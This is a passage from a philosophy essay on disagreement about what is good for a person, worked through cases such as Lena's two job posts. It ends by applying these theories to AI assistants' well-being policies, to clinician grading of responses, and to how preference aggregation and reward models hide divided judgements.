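Post C is then determinately better for her than either of the others, because both friends' outlooks favour it. There is no determinate answer as to whether A or B is better for her. This is a drawback, because Gamester also thinks that people who inquire into an evaluative question usually presuppose that it has a determinate answer. If the friends came to believe that neither would ever have reason to change their mind, they would have to give up that presupposition about A and B, though they might still want different things for her.

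On an expressivist view, the non-evaluative facts don't settle Lena's case conceptually, because someone can accept them all and hold either norm without misusing a word. It is less clear what it would mean for them to settle it metaphysically. An expressivist can say that Lena's enjoyment makes A better for her, but in saying so, the expressivist expresses her own norm, and someone with a different norm will disagree. On Gamester's account, the facts settle the matter rationally only where all reasonable outlooks lead to the same judgement, as they do for post C.

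### Can both friends be right?

On Gamester's view, neither friend is determinately right about A and B. A relativist says both are right, each by their own standard. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, and their usual examples are about taste. If one person says oysters are delicious and another says they are not, we may not think either is mistaken.

On the simplest version, "A is better for Lena" means that A is better *by the speaker's standard*. Post A scores higher on the first friend's weights and post B on the second's, so both friends' claims are true. But then they don't disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". The second friend could reply "Yes, A is better for her by your standard, and B is better by mine" without contradicting the first.

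More sophisticated relativists say that the friends are considering a single claim, which is true relative to one standard and false relative to the other. One friend accepts the claim and the other rejects it, so this looks more like disagreement. But accepting and rejecting the same claim may not be enough for disagreement. Suppose "It is raining" expresses a claim that is true on some days and false on others. Someone who accepts it on Monday doesn't disagree with someone who rejects it on Tuesday, because they are judging the weather on different days. If Lena's friends are only judging by different standards, it isn't obvious that they disagree either.

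The relativist can answer that people who judge the weather on Tuesday don't think Monday's judgement was wrong, whereas Lena's second friend does think the first friend's judgement is wrong, because he assesses it by his own standard, and by that standard B is better. This restores the disagreement but makes it harder to call faultless, since the second friend thinks the first has accepted something false. The relativist might use "faultless" to mean only that neither friend has been careless or misapplied their own standard, but a realist could agree with that.

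Relativism also doesn't seem to answer Lena's question. If she asks which post would be better for her and someone answers that A is better by one standard and B by another, she learns nothing new. Her friends are probably still arguing because they want different things for her. A relativist can include this conflict in the theory, but then an expressivist would say that the conflict of attitudes is the disagreement, and that relative truth adds nothing to it.

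For the relativist, the non-evaluative facts metaphysically settle what is good for a person only relative to a standard. They make A better relative to one friend's weights and B better relative to the other's, but they don't make either set of weights the right one. They also don't settle the question conceptually or rationally, because the friends can disagree even when both understand the words and reason perfectly well.

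### Whose standpoint counts?

Constructivists such as Sharon Street also think that value depends on people's attitudes, but they want to leave more room for mistakes. Street starts with a person's practical standpoint, meaning everything the person values and all their judgements about what counts as a reason for what. A claim about the person's reasons is correct if it follows from that standpoint together with the non-evaluative facts. For example, a woman who cares more about her health than anything else, but smokes because she thinks it is harmless, is wrong about what she has reason to do.

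Street calls her view Humean because what a person has reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. She accepts that someone with terrible values could be perfectly consistent and would then have reason to do terrible things. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that some conclusions follow from the standpoint of anyone who acts at all.

It is clear whose standpoint counts in the case of the smoker, but less clear when Lena's friends judge what is good for her. Suppose Lena gives enjoyment twice as much weight as achievement. Post A then scores 2 × 8 + 4 = 20 and post B scores 2 × 6 + 7 = 19. If her standpoint counts, A is better for her, so the friend who prefers B is mistaken and the friend who prefers A is right, although that friend uses the wrong weight. But if the standpoint of the person judging counts, both friends are right, and constructivism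 has the same problems as relativism.

Lena's standpoint seems the natural one to choose, since it is her life, but it includes what she values for other people as well as for herself. Suppose she cares most about a charity, and the post that would help it most would also exhaust her and make her miserable. She may have most reason to take the post, but it doesn't follow that taking it would be better for *her*. A constructivist could count only what she wants for her own sake. But Darwall's depressed man doesn't think he is worth caring about and may want nothing for his own sake. If so, this view has the strange result that nothing is good for him, even though an evening with friends could be.

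The rational care theory suggests the judge's standpoint instead, because it concerns what people who care about Lena should want for her, and those people have their own values. A constructivist might hope that caring for someone commits everyone to the same conclusions, whatever else they value, much as acting does on the Kantian view. But Brown's hedonist and ascetic both care about their friend and want opposite things for that friend. Unless one of them has misunderstood what caring involves, caring doesn't commit them to a single answer.

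If what is good for Lena depends on her own standpoint, the facts her friends agree on settle the question metaphysically, because those facts include her values, but only as far as her values are precise enough to give an answer. The facts don't settle it conceptually, since someone can deny that Lena's values decide the matter without contradicting herself. Competent reasoners also wouldn't all reach the same answer from these facts unless they all accepted this form of constructivism. If what is good for Lena depends instead on the judge's standpoint, the facts settle the question only relative to each judge.

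### Is nothing bad for anyone?

An error theorist about well-being thinks that Lena's friends are both wrong, like two astrologers who disagree about whether Mars or Venus will bring someone luck. The astrologers' beliefs conflict, and both are false because planets don't bring luck.

Most error theorists have focused on morality. They usually argue that claims such as "Murder is wrong" could be true only if the world contained very strange properties, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*. One example is a reason that applies to people regardless of what they want. If someone has promised to give away his car, we think he has a moral reason to hand it over even if doing so would satisfy none of his desires. Error theorists say that moral talk commits us to irreducible reasons like this, and that there are none.

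Some of them still rely on claims about well-being. Richard Joyce, for example, thinks that an error theorist can have reasons of self-interest to be nice to other people. Fletcher (2018), in *Pain for the moral error theory?*, argues that they can't reject morality and keep well-being:

1. If the arguments for the moral error theory succeed, similar arguments show that nothing is good or bad for anyone.
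2. Some things are good or bad for people.
3. So the arguments for the moral error theory don't succeed.

An error theorist who denies the second premise has to say that no pain has ever been bad for the person who felt it, and that no life has ever gone better than another for the person living it. The premise doesn't depend on any particular theory of well-being, and it is hard to think of anything in philosophy that is more certain, though Fletcher doesn't claim that it is beyond doubt.

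Fletcher modelled his argument on an older one about reasons for belief. Defenders of the older argument say that if there are no moral reasons, there are no reasons to believe anything either, including the error theory. A common reply is that a reason for belief may just be something that makes a person more likely to believe the truth, and there is nothing strange about that. Fletcher thinks that error theorists can't make a similar reply about well-being. As with his two communities, people could disagree about whether fun or contemplation is good for someone without all having the same ordinary property in mind. He grants that the older argument has one advantage, because it might show that error theorists can't coherently argue for their own view.

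The error theorist could still try to show that being good for someone is some ordinary property, such as being pleasant. Fletcher says his examples are evidence against this but don't rule it out. Well-being might be pleasure even though people can talk about it without having pleasure in mind, just as they can talk about water without having H₂O in mind. But the error theorist would also have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rescue morality by showing that moral wrongness is an ordinary property too.

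Ridge replies that Fletcher's argument fails to distinguish claims about welfare from claims about what a person prudentially ought to do. It is almost impossible to deny that a life of overwhelming pain contains less welfare than a life full of pleasure. Ridge holds that welfare is connected to reasons only if reasons exist, so an argument that there are none doesn't show that nothing is bad for anyone. Fletcher's first premise is therefore false for claims about welfare.

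The first premise is more plausible for claims about what people prudentially ought to do, but the second premise is less plausible for those claims. Ridge's strict altruist, for example, denies that people have special reasons to look after themselves but can still think that a toothache is bad for the person who has it.

Ridge's reply works well for agony, because he thinks the concept of welfare may include the idea that pain reduces it, other things being equal. It is less clear how the reply would work for Lena's two posts. Ridge explains disagreements like her friends' by their views about what people have reason to do. If nobody has a reason to do anything, it is hard to see what could make one friend's weights correct. Someone who denied that there are any reasons could therefore accept that agony is bad for Lena, and even that the meaning of "welfare" settles this, but might still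 have to say that nothing settles which post is better for her.

A thoroughgoing error theorist wouldn't accept even the claim about agony. She thinks no facts could make anything better for anyone, so the facts about Lena's enjoyment and aims can't make either post better for Lena. On this view, competent reasoners could only conclude that neither post is better. If Lena's friends came to believe this, they would no longer disagree about what is good for her, but one might still hope she takes post A and the other that she takes post B.

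## Does the person's own view settle the matter?

Lena's friends have been arguing about which post would be better for her without asking Lena. Suppose she now says that it would be post B. Many people would think this ends the argument, because it is her life and she is the best judge of it. But "she is the best judge" could mean three different things:

- Lena knows more than anyone else about her own life.
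- Lena's attitudes make things good for her.
- Lena has the right to decide which post to take.

People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A hedonist may agree that nobody knows better than Lena how much she enjoys her evenings, but deny that her approval makes them good for her. A desire theorist may think that Lena will benefit from getting what she wants at fifty, but that she is bad at predicting what she will want then. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would benefit a patient can still think it wrong to operate without her consent.

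In ordinary life, Lena's knowledge, though limited, is an excellent reason to listen to her. Railton (1989), in *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, points out that we say experience has given some people a clearer idea of what is good for them. In a residual disagreement, however, the friends already know every non-evaluative fact that Lena knows, including how each post would feel to her and that she thinks B would be better. She might still have better judgement about what matters in her life, but someone would have to argue for that, since people sometimes see their friends' lives more clearly than their own.

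Lena's right to decide doesn't settle the dispute either. The friend who prefers post A can accept that the choice is hers, help her pack for post B, and still think she will be worse off there.

If Lena's attitudes make things good for her, the facts about those attitudes might settle which post is better for her. But the view that attitudes make things good for a person is subjectivism about well-being, which many philosophers reject. The hedonist already knows that Lena wants B. He will change his mind only if he also accepts that what she wants determines what is good for her, which is the evaluative claim he and the desire theorist dispute.

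Subjectivists also disagree about which attitudes count. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, counts only what a person wants for her own sake, so a wish to take post B for her brother's sake wouldn't count. Heathwood (2014) says in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most desire theorists think fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more, but that they agree less about whether it matters how long she has had the desire. Believing that a post is better for her also doesn't seem to make it so, because when Lena wonders which post would be better for her, she isn't trying to predict what she will conclude.

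### Things that leave a person cold

A more modest claim is that nothing can be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Railton thought that anything good in itself for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware of it. He wrote that denying this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call the requirement internalism about a person's good. It makes a person's attitudes a condition on what is good for her, which is weaker than saying that they determine it. Sobel separates these two roles in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*. For example, someone who thinks friendship benefits only people who care about it can accept the requirement without being a subjectivist.

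Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, examines what the requirement should say. She imagines a newspaper writer, Samia, who takes no pleasure in writing, feels drained by it, and sees no value in it beyond her salary. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia. But a friendship can be good for someone who isn't thinking about it at the moment, and many philosophers think a person can benefit from something she never hears about. Hawkins therefore proposes a condition with two parts:

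1. If a person is aware of something, it is good in itself for her at that time only if she responds positively to it then, or has a continuing positive engagement with it.
2. If she is unaware of it, it is good in itself for her at that time only if she would have responded positively had she been aware of it.

The condition gives an odd result for Darwall's novelist. He knows about his pleasure and welcomes it, so the pleasure can be good for him. But he doesn't know that he is under an illusion and would be mortified to find out, so being under the illusion can't be good for him. His two friends could both accept the condition and still disagree about whether the pleasure is worth having when it comes from the illusion.

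Hawkins applies her condition only to goods that a person already has, not to those she could have in the future. Her example, borrowed from Fletcher, is Miserable Maud, a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, the best choice for Maud may be to start changing her religious outlook. Yet she could know exactly how much pleasure this would bring her and still not want to do it. Lena's posts are both in the future, so on Hawkins's account one of them could be better for her even if nothing about it attracts her now, provided she would respond positively to what she found there.

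Dale Dorsey formulates a stricter version of the requirement, on which a thing is good for a person only if she takes a valuing attitude towards it. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, objects that infants and cats can't take such an attitude towards anything, though happiness is surely good for them. He also imagines someone who spends her whole life eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but doesn't value enjoyment. Dorsey's version may imply that her life went no better for her than a life spent staring at a wall. Fanciullo thinks the requirement should be only that the person has some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

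Hawkins doesn't claim to prove that any such requirement holds, and she says that philosophers' intuitions about it seem irreconcilably divided. Even if it holds, it only rules things out. Lena would respond warmly to her pleasant evenings in post A and to the aims she achieved in post B, so both posts meet the requirement and it doesn't rank them.

### Asking a better-informed Lena

Subjectivists who want a ranking often look to what a person would want if she knew more. Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A desire counts as rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt tells him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after this therapy,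 and thinks the answer will settle what to choose.

Railton's version adds a step. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want or pursue if they looked at their situation with full and vivid information and made no mistakes in reasoning. This step matters because a fully informed person has different needs from their actual self. A fully informed Lena wouldn't want to take an accounting course, since she would already know what it taught, but she might well want the actual Lena to take it.

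If a theory like this is true, the agreed facts already include the answer to the friends' question. Whether a fully informed Lena would want the actual Lena to take post B is a psychological fact about her, so the two friends already know it. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes Railton's view as holding that what is good for a person consists of natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinions. If the informed Lena would want the actual Lena to take B, the friend who prefers A is wrong.

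She can still deny it without misusing any words, because Railton's theory, like the claim that water is H₂O, isn't true by definition. The theory would settle the case if true, but it isn't one of the facts the friends have agreed on.

### Can one person know what every life is like?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable, mainly because a fully informed person has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside, and perhaps no one person can know this about all of them at once.

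Suppose that in one possible life, Lena never leaves the village where she was born and never thinks of leaving. If the informed Lena has already lived in three cities, she can't experience the village as someone who has known nothing else would. If she lives in the village first, that may change how she reacts to the cities. We could wipe her memory between lives and restore it all at the end, but then one person, with one temperament, has to judge all the lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the related problem that some of Lena's possible lives may be so different that she would live them as different persons.

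The order in which Lena tries the two posts could decide which one comes out ahead. Post A does so only if enjoyment has more than 1.5 times the weight of aims. Suppose that trying A first would leave the informed Lena with a weight of 1.8, because she had got used to enjoying herself. A would then score 18.4 and B 17.8. If trying B first would leave her with a weight of 1.2, A would score 13.6 and B 14.2. She has the same information in both cases, so full information doesn't settle which post she would want unless the order is also specified.

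A defender of informed-desire theories can reply that we often make such comparisons. Someone who emigrated at thirty can compare life in the two countries, although she can't now experience the old one as she did at twenty. Lena has to compare only two posts, not every life she could lead. If every sensible way of informing her led to the same preference, it wouldn't matter that none was perfect. The reply seems right about many choices, such as whether to stay in a job she hates. It helps less with posts as evenly matched as A and B, where small differences in how she learns the facts can reverse her preference.

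### Who chooses the adviser?

We also have to decide what the informed Lena should be like. Railton asks for vivid information, but a vivid picture of an operation might put a patient off surgery that she needs. An informed Lena who had lived a thousand lives might find the actual Lena's prospects so dull that she stopped caring how the actual Lena's life went. We could specify an adviser who keeps her sense of proportion and still cares, but we would be using our own view of what is good for Lena to do so.

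We test colours in daylight because things already have their colours and daylight helps us see them. If the adviser's conditions worked like daylight, they would help her discover what was already good for Lena, independently of what the adviser wanted. Subjectivists can't justify the conditions this way, because they think the adviser's wants *make* things good for Lena. David Enoch has pressed this objection against idealised theories of value in general.

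The best reply is that information matters because it shows us what a person really cares about. Dorsey gives the example of someone who wants to become President of the United States but wouldn't if he understood what the job involved. It is natural to say that he valued only the job as he imagined it. This reply justifies correcting Lena's false beliefs about the posts without assuming anything about what is good for her. But we can't use it to choose between weights of 1.8 and 1.2, since neither comes from a false belief.

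Rosati also doubts that the adviser would have authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu (1997), Rosati thinks the theory identifies a person with her present motives and so can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of her motivation. If Lena wants to become braver, for instance, the adviser can take that into account.

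As Hawkins describes it, Rosati's form of internalism holds that something is good for a person only if she would want it for herself in ideal conditions for judgement, and only if she cares, in ordinary life, about what she would want in those conditions. Hawkins objects that people trust judgements made in different conditions. Maud might trust only the judgements she would make after a long fast, while someone else would dismiss these as the product of hunger. Even if one set of conditions did reveal what was good for Maud, she might not care what she would want in them.

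Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self also can't want the actual person to want something it would be irrational for her to want. Suppose the informed Lena knows that post B would lead to a wonderful friendship, but the actual Lena has no way of learning this and every reason to expect to be lonely there. The informed Lena can hardly want her to want B. What the informed Lena can reasonably want depends on what she could reliably tell the actual Lena.

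Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the view that a person's actual desires count, which removes the need to choose an adviser. The standard worry is that people want some things because of mistakes. For example, someone may want to drink from a glass of petrol because she thinks it contains water. A defender of actual desires can reply that she wants water, and drinking the petrol won't satisfy that desire. But the view makes some people's present desires harder to deal with.

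### Depressed Dave

Fletcher describes Depressed Dave, whose illness has left him with no desire that staying alive would fulfil. With medical help, he would have a much better life. Fletcher uses the case against Humeanism about reasons, the view that people have a reason to do something only if it helps fulfil a desire they have. On this view, Dave has no reason to get help. That is very hard to accept, and his lack of any desire that help would serve makes his need for it seem more urgent.

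The case isn't aimed at desire theories of well-being. A desire theorist can say that help would be good for Dave because he would recover, want many things and get them. But she then has to count desires he doesn't have yet, and she may not want to count every new desire. If a drug gave him a strong craving each morning and another dose satisfied it, he would have many fulfilled desires, but most people would doubt that this was good for him.

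It isn't clear what a fully informed Dave would want, because depression isn't just a lack of information or an error in reasoning. If the informed Dave is still depressed, he may want nothing for himself. If the theory specifies that he is also cured, its defenders need a reason why the cured Dave's wants are the ones that count. Rosati excludes clinical depression from the ordinary conditions for good judgement, along with drunkenness and delusion. Hardly anyone would object, but if the reason is that depression prevents people from seeing what is good for them, we must already have some idea of what is good for them.

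Hawkins discusses an imaginary man so depressed that he can't respond positively to anything, including his family's love. She thinks treatment would be a good choice for him because of the life it could lead to, but that the love isn't good for him in itself while he can't respond to it. Others insist that the love is good for him in itself even then. Both sides accept the same description of the man, so this is close to a disagreement that remains after all the non-evaluative facts are agreed. Asking him wouldn't help, because his inability to value the love is one of the facts they agree on.

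### Wanting little because one has had little

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Suppose Amina grew up in a place where girls don't go to school. She wants to run her household well, see her sisters and have healthy children. She has all three, and says her life is going well. If she doesn't know what an education would be like, an informed-desire theorist can ask what she would want if she did. The case is harder if she does know and still prefers her life as it is.

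Circumstances shape everyone's preferences, so the fact that deprivation produced Amina's preference isn't enough reason to discount it. A pianist whose hands have become arthritic may come to love gardening, and few people would discount that love. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives highly, and dismissing what they say just because they have adapted would be insulting. To treat Amina differently from the pianist, we need a view about which influences give us reason to discount a preference, and the history of their preferences doesn't supply one. We could ask whether Amina would keep her preference after living both lives, but she would then need to compare them from a single standpoint, and the order in which she lived them might affect her answer.

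Even people who agree that only desires matter could disagree about which life is better for Amina. Suppose that with an education she would want ten things and get seven of them. In her present life she wants three things and gets all three. If a frustrated desire counts against her as much as a fulfilled one counts for her, her present life scores 3 and the educated life scores 7 − 3 = 4. If frustration counts twice as much, the educated life scores 7 − 6 = 1. Amina may have her own view about how bad frustrated desires are, but she formed it in one of the two lives being compared.

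Fletcher's Colin, who grew up in a cult, is a more extreme case. Escaping would fulfill none of his current desires, yet he would have a much better life outside. Fletcher points out that even a desire theorist can say this, if Colin would end up with more fulfilled desires. In that case, escaping is good for Colin because of desires he doesn't have yet, and his present view counts against it.

### Wanting one's life to go badly

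A person's desires can also fail to settle whether their life goes well. The philosopher Ben Bradley imagines a man, Epimenides, with two desires. One, of strength 5, is for an apple, which he doesn't get. The other, of strength 10, is for his life to go badly. On a simple desire theory, not getting the apple counts as −5. If his life goes badly, his second desire is satisfied, so his total is −5 + 10 = 5 and his life goes well. If his life goes well, his second desire is frustrated, so his total is −5 − 10 = −15 and his life goes badly. The theory therefore implies that his life goes well if and only if it doesn't.

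Davies (2023) explains in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* that some subjectivists can avoid the paradox by counting a person's judgements about what is good for him instead of his desires. Epimenides can want his life to go badly, but he can't coherently judge that it is good for him for something to be bad for him, so a subjectivist who counts only coherent judgements can ignore that judgement.

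Davies then constructs a case that this reply doesn't cover. Pythagoras has spent his life avoiding the number ten. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him have been satisfied, and his life is exactly neutral apart from a tenth judgement, that it is good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements are satisfied. If the tenth judgement is satisfied, the total is ten, so it isn't satisfied. If it isn't satisfied, the total is nine, so it is. The theory therefore can't determine whether his life went well, badly or neither.

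Dorsey's theory requires a person's judgements to be coherent and fully considered, but Davies argues that neither requirement excludes Pythagoras's judgement. It doesn't contradict itself, and he could have satisfied it if just eight of the others had been satisfied. He doesn't hold it out of ignorance either, since he no longer thinks ten is unlucky and only wants to avoid it for its own sake. A subjectivist can't call the judgement irrational on the grounds that going over ten isn't really bad for anyone, because subjectivists think that whether it's bad for Pythagoras depends on his own values.

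Subjectivists could exclude judgements that lead to paradox. Davies accepts that this is possible but wants a reason for excluding them other than avoiding the paradox. I don't think cases this strange show that subjectivism is false, since sentences about truth also lead to paradoxes and few people conclude that nothing is true. Lena's case involves no such self-reference. The more ordinary case of a man who hates himself and wants to be miserable is more troubling for the idea that a person's own view settles what is good for him. His friends can know how sincerely he wants this without concluding that misery would benefit him.

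### When the judges still differ

Lena's friends should still give her view considerable weight. In practice, they don't know everything about her, and she is usually the best source on what she enjoys, what she is tired of and what she would regret. If she says that a quiet evening would be lonely, they should believe her unless they have a good reason not to. Dave's case suggests that her authority on these matters can be weaker about the future than about the present, and that illness can weaken it further.

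Lena's attitudes also matter on most theories of well-being, though not always in the same way. If a friend sees no reason to prefer either weighting enjoyment 3 to 1 or weighting it equally, it seems reasonable for him to use Lena's own weights, since she will have to live with the result. This is also an evaluative judgement, and a convinced hedonist would reject it. But the friend assumes less than a subjectivist does, because he can use Lena's weights without thinking that they are correct by definition or that she could never be mistaken.

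Lena's right to decide is the most secure of the three, because it doesn't depend on her being right. People are reluctant to let others decide what is good for them, and a friend who is convinced that Lena is mistaken can argue with her but normally shouldn't make the decision for her. Most people think this right is weaker for a young child, or for someone whose illness leaves him unable to weigh the choice at all, though they disagree about where to draw the line. But Lena's right to decide doesn't settle which post would be better for her, so if she asks her friends that and they say "It's up to you", they haven't answered her question.

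## Where do AI assistants meet conflicting judgements about a user's well-being?

If Lena's friends tell her that it's up to her, she may ask an AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The assistant will have far less information about her than the friends in the thought experiment have, and it may get some facts wrong. It will still reply, and its developer has trained it to give some kinds of reply more often than others, based partly on judgements about what is good for users. The people who make those judgements can read the same conversation and disagree.

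### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document called *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to what the user wants at the moment. They want this concern to come from care for the user, without becoming paternalistic or dishonest. For example, if a user mentions that his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

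Askell and colleagues take a similar approach to reliance on the assistant. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to a user who just wants working code. It is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest. Claude can give people emotional support while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues also tell Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to use it more than is good for them.

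These instructions draw on several ideas of well-being. Their appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection is close to an informed-desire theory of what is good for her. Askell and colleagues also associate real care with honesty, genuine connection and personal growth, which could come from an objective list of goods. They want people to leave a conversation feeling better off, too, which a hedonist would welcome.

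Usually these ideas lead to the same advice. But suppose Tom, a widower, talks to Claude for two hours every evening. He enjoys the conversations and feels better after each one, but he has stopped seeing his friends. Claude could keep him company and also encourage him to ring them. If Tom replies that he has thought it over and prefers the evenings as they are, he seems to have endorsed his reliance on Claude. Someone who thinks friendship is good for people whether or not they want it will still say Tom is losing out.

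The constitution doesn't define well-being in a way that would settle Tom's case. Its description of a trusted friend who cares about us is closest to Darwall's rational care theory, which also leaves open what a caring person should want. Anthropic left such questions open deliberately. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company hopes that Claude, like people, can behave ethically without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell accepted that ethical disagreement is real but thought that people across cultures share some ethics, including that they like others who look out for them without being paternalistic.

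A Lawfare commentary objects that the constitution reflects the outlook of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, because it gives such a central place to individual well-being and self-determination. This matters when people disagree about how far someone's good depends on her own choices. Suppose a woman asks whether to move abroad, away from her ageing parents. Her aunt may think that living near them is part of a good life for her niece, and not merely a duty that leaves her worse off. An adviser who treats the parents' needs only as a reason for self-sacrifice has already sided against the aunt.

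### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the document now has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

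Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an OpenAI example very close to Lena's case. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes these assumptions visible and lets her correct them. If Lena had said how much enjoyment mattered to her compared with achieving her aims, the model could tell her which post fitted her priorities. Her two friends already know which post fits her priorities, and they still disagree about which is better for her.

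OpenAI also warns that a model is being paternalistic if it secretly decides what someone really wants, though it may help him think, for instance before he sends an angry email he could regret. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him one simple question and place the order if he confirms he wants to make an exception. If he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask anything.

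The main new criticism in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the revision, is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The sweets example seems to me to fit this criticism, since little is at stake and asking one question barely intrudes. The case would be harder if the man had asked for help to stop writing to a former partner who made him miserable, and then confirmed that he wanted to write to her tonight.

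Most of these rules concern who should decide, so a hedonist and a perfectionist could both accept them. OpenAI also has rules that depend more on a view of what is good for people. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec in October 2025. The section discourages language or behaviour that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It sits at the "root" level of OpenAI's instructions, so neither users nor developers can override it. Tom could therefore get the chocolate fondant by confirming that he wanted it, but he couldn't switch off this protection by confirming that he preferred the assistant to his friends.

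OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To decide whether Tom's two hours on the site each evening are non-beneficial, OpenAI would need to know more about him and also have a view about whether his enjoyment makes up for the friendships he has dropped.

OpenAI's rules on flattery are easier to accept, whichever theory of well-being one holds. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that the February 2025 version of the Model Spec compared a good assistant to a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that hands out praise. Infobae reports that under the October 2026 version, users can ask a model to adopt a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want this merely from a guess about what they would like to hear.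 Someone could think the deluded novelist was better off for his illusion and still want an assistant to give him accurate sales figures when he asked for them.

### When graders disagree about the same conversation

To find out whether models follow rules like these, developers ask people to grade their responses. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* describes how psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to users in serious situations, such as those involving suicide, psychosis or emotional reliance on the assistant. Clinicians judging whether the same response was desirable agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

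Clinicians disagreed about roughly a quarter of the judgements, but that rate alone doesn't show how much their standards differed. As with the imagined survey about Lena's posts, slips could account for all the disagreement if clinicians with identical standards each ticked the wrong box about 15 per cent of the time. Clinicians could also agree often without thinking alike. If two of them each called 80 per cent of responses desirable at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

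The reasons for a disagreement matter more here than its frequency. Suppose two clinicians read a conversation in which Tom says that he has stopped seeing his friends, and the assistant replies warmly without mentioning them. One clinician marks the reply desirable and the other marks it undesirable. They might be disagreeing about any of the following:

- **Tom's condition.** One thinks he is depressed, and the other thinks he is grieving in an ordinary way. A longer interview with Tom might settle this.
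- **The effects of the reply.** One expects him to ring a friend if the assistant suggests it, and the other expects him to feel judged and stop talking to anyone. Researchers could test such predictions by following people like Tom.
- **Tom's good.** They agree that he is grieving, that he will be content, and that he won't see his friends again, but one thinks his life will be worse for it and the other doesn't.
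- **The assistant's role.** They agree that he would be better off seeing his friends, but one thinks a program has no business telling him so.

Only the third is a disagreement about what is good for Tom. In practice the clinicians have only a few pages of text, so disagreements about Tom's condition and the effects of the reply probably explain many of their conflicting grades. To use the 71 to 77 per cent as evidence of conflict over what is good for users, one would have to show that a substantial part of the disagreement has some other source.

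The wording of a grading guide can also combine a factual question with an evaluative one, as the word "futile" did in Charlie Gard's case. Two clinicians could both tick "unhealthy reliance" when one means that Tom panics if he can't log in, and the other means that nobody should spend so many evenings this way, however cheerful they are.

### How one number can hide two judgements

Developers don't usually train a model on the graders' reasons. In the most common method, which Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, people compare possible responses and choose the one they prefer, and training on their choices makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. A simple version has five steps:

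1. The developer writes a rubric that tells graders what to look for.
2. Each grader reads a conversation and chooses between two responses.
3. The developer combines the choices, for example by taking a vote.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict the choices by giving every response a single score.
5. The developer trains the assistant to produce responses with higher scores.

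The rubric may settle part of the dispute before anyone grades a response. If it rewards replies that encourage contact with other people, a hedonist and a perfectionist can both see which reply does this, so they will agree about the grade even if the hedonist thinks the higher-graded reply was worse for Tom. A report that the assistant "supports well-being" in 90 per cent of conversations is then a mixed claim in Alexandrova's sense, because it combines a count of replies with a judgement about which replies are good for people.

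Without such a rubric, the disagreement can disappear at the third step. Suppose ten graders compare a reply that keeps Tom company with one that also suggests ringing a friend, and six prefer the first. A majority vote records only that the first is better. If graders split this way over a hundred similar conversations, the assistant learns from a hundred examples that all favour the first kind of reply, with no record that four in ten graders disagreed.

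Averaging can hide the split as well. Suppose ten graders rate the first reply from 1 to 7, and six give it a 6 while four give it a 2. The average is (6 × 6 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 4.4. Ten graders who all found the reply mediocre would produce the same average if six gave it a 4 and four gave it a 5. The assistant's training would be the same in both cases, even though the first group is sharply divided about what Tom needs and the second hardly disagrees.

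The developer could avoid both problems by keeping all ten choices, and the reward model would still lose the difference. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a grader preferring the first reply depends only on the gap between the two scores:

*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

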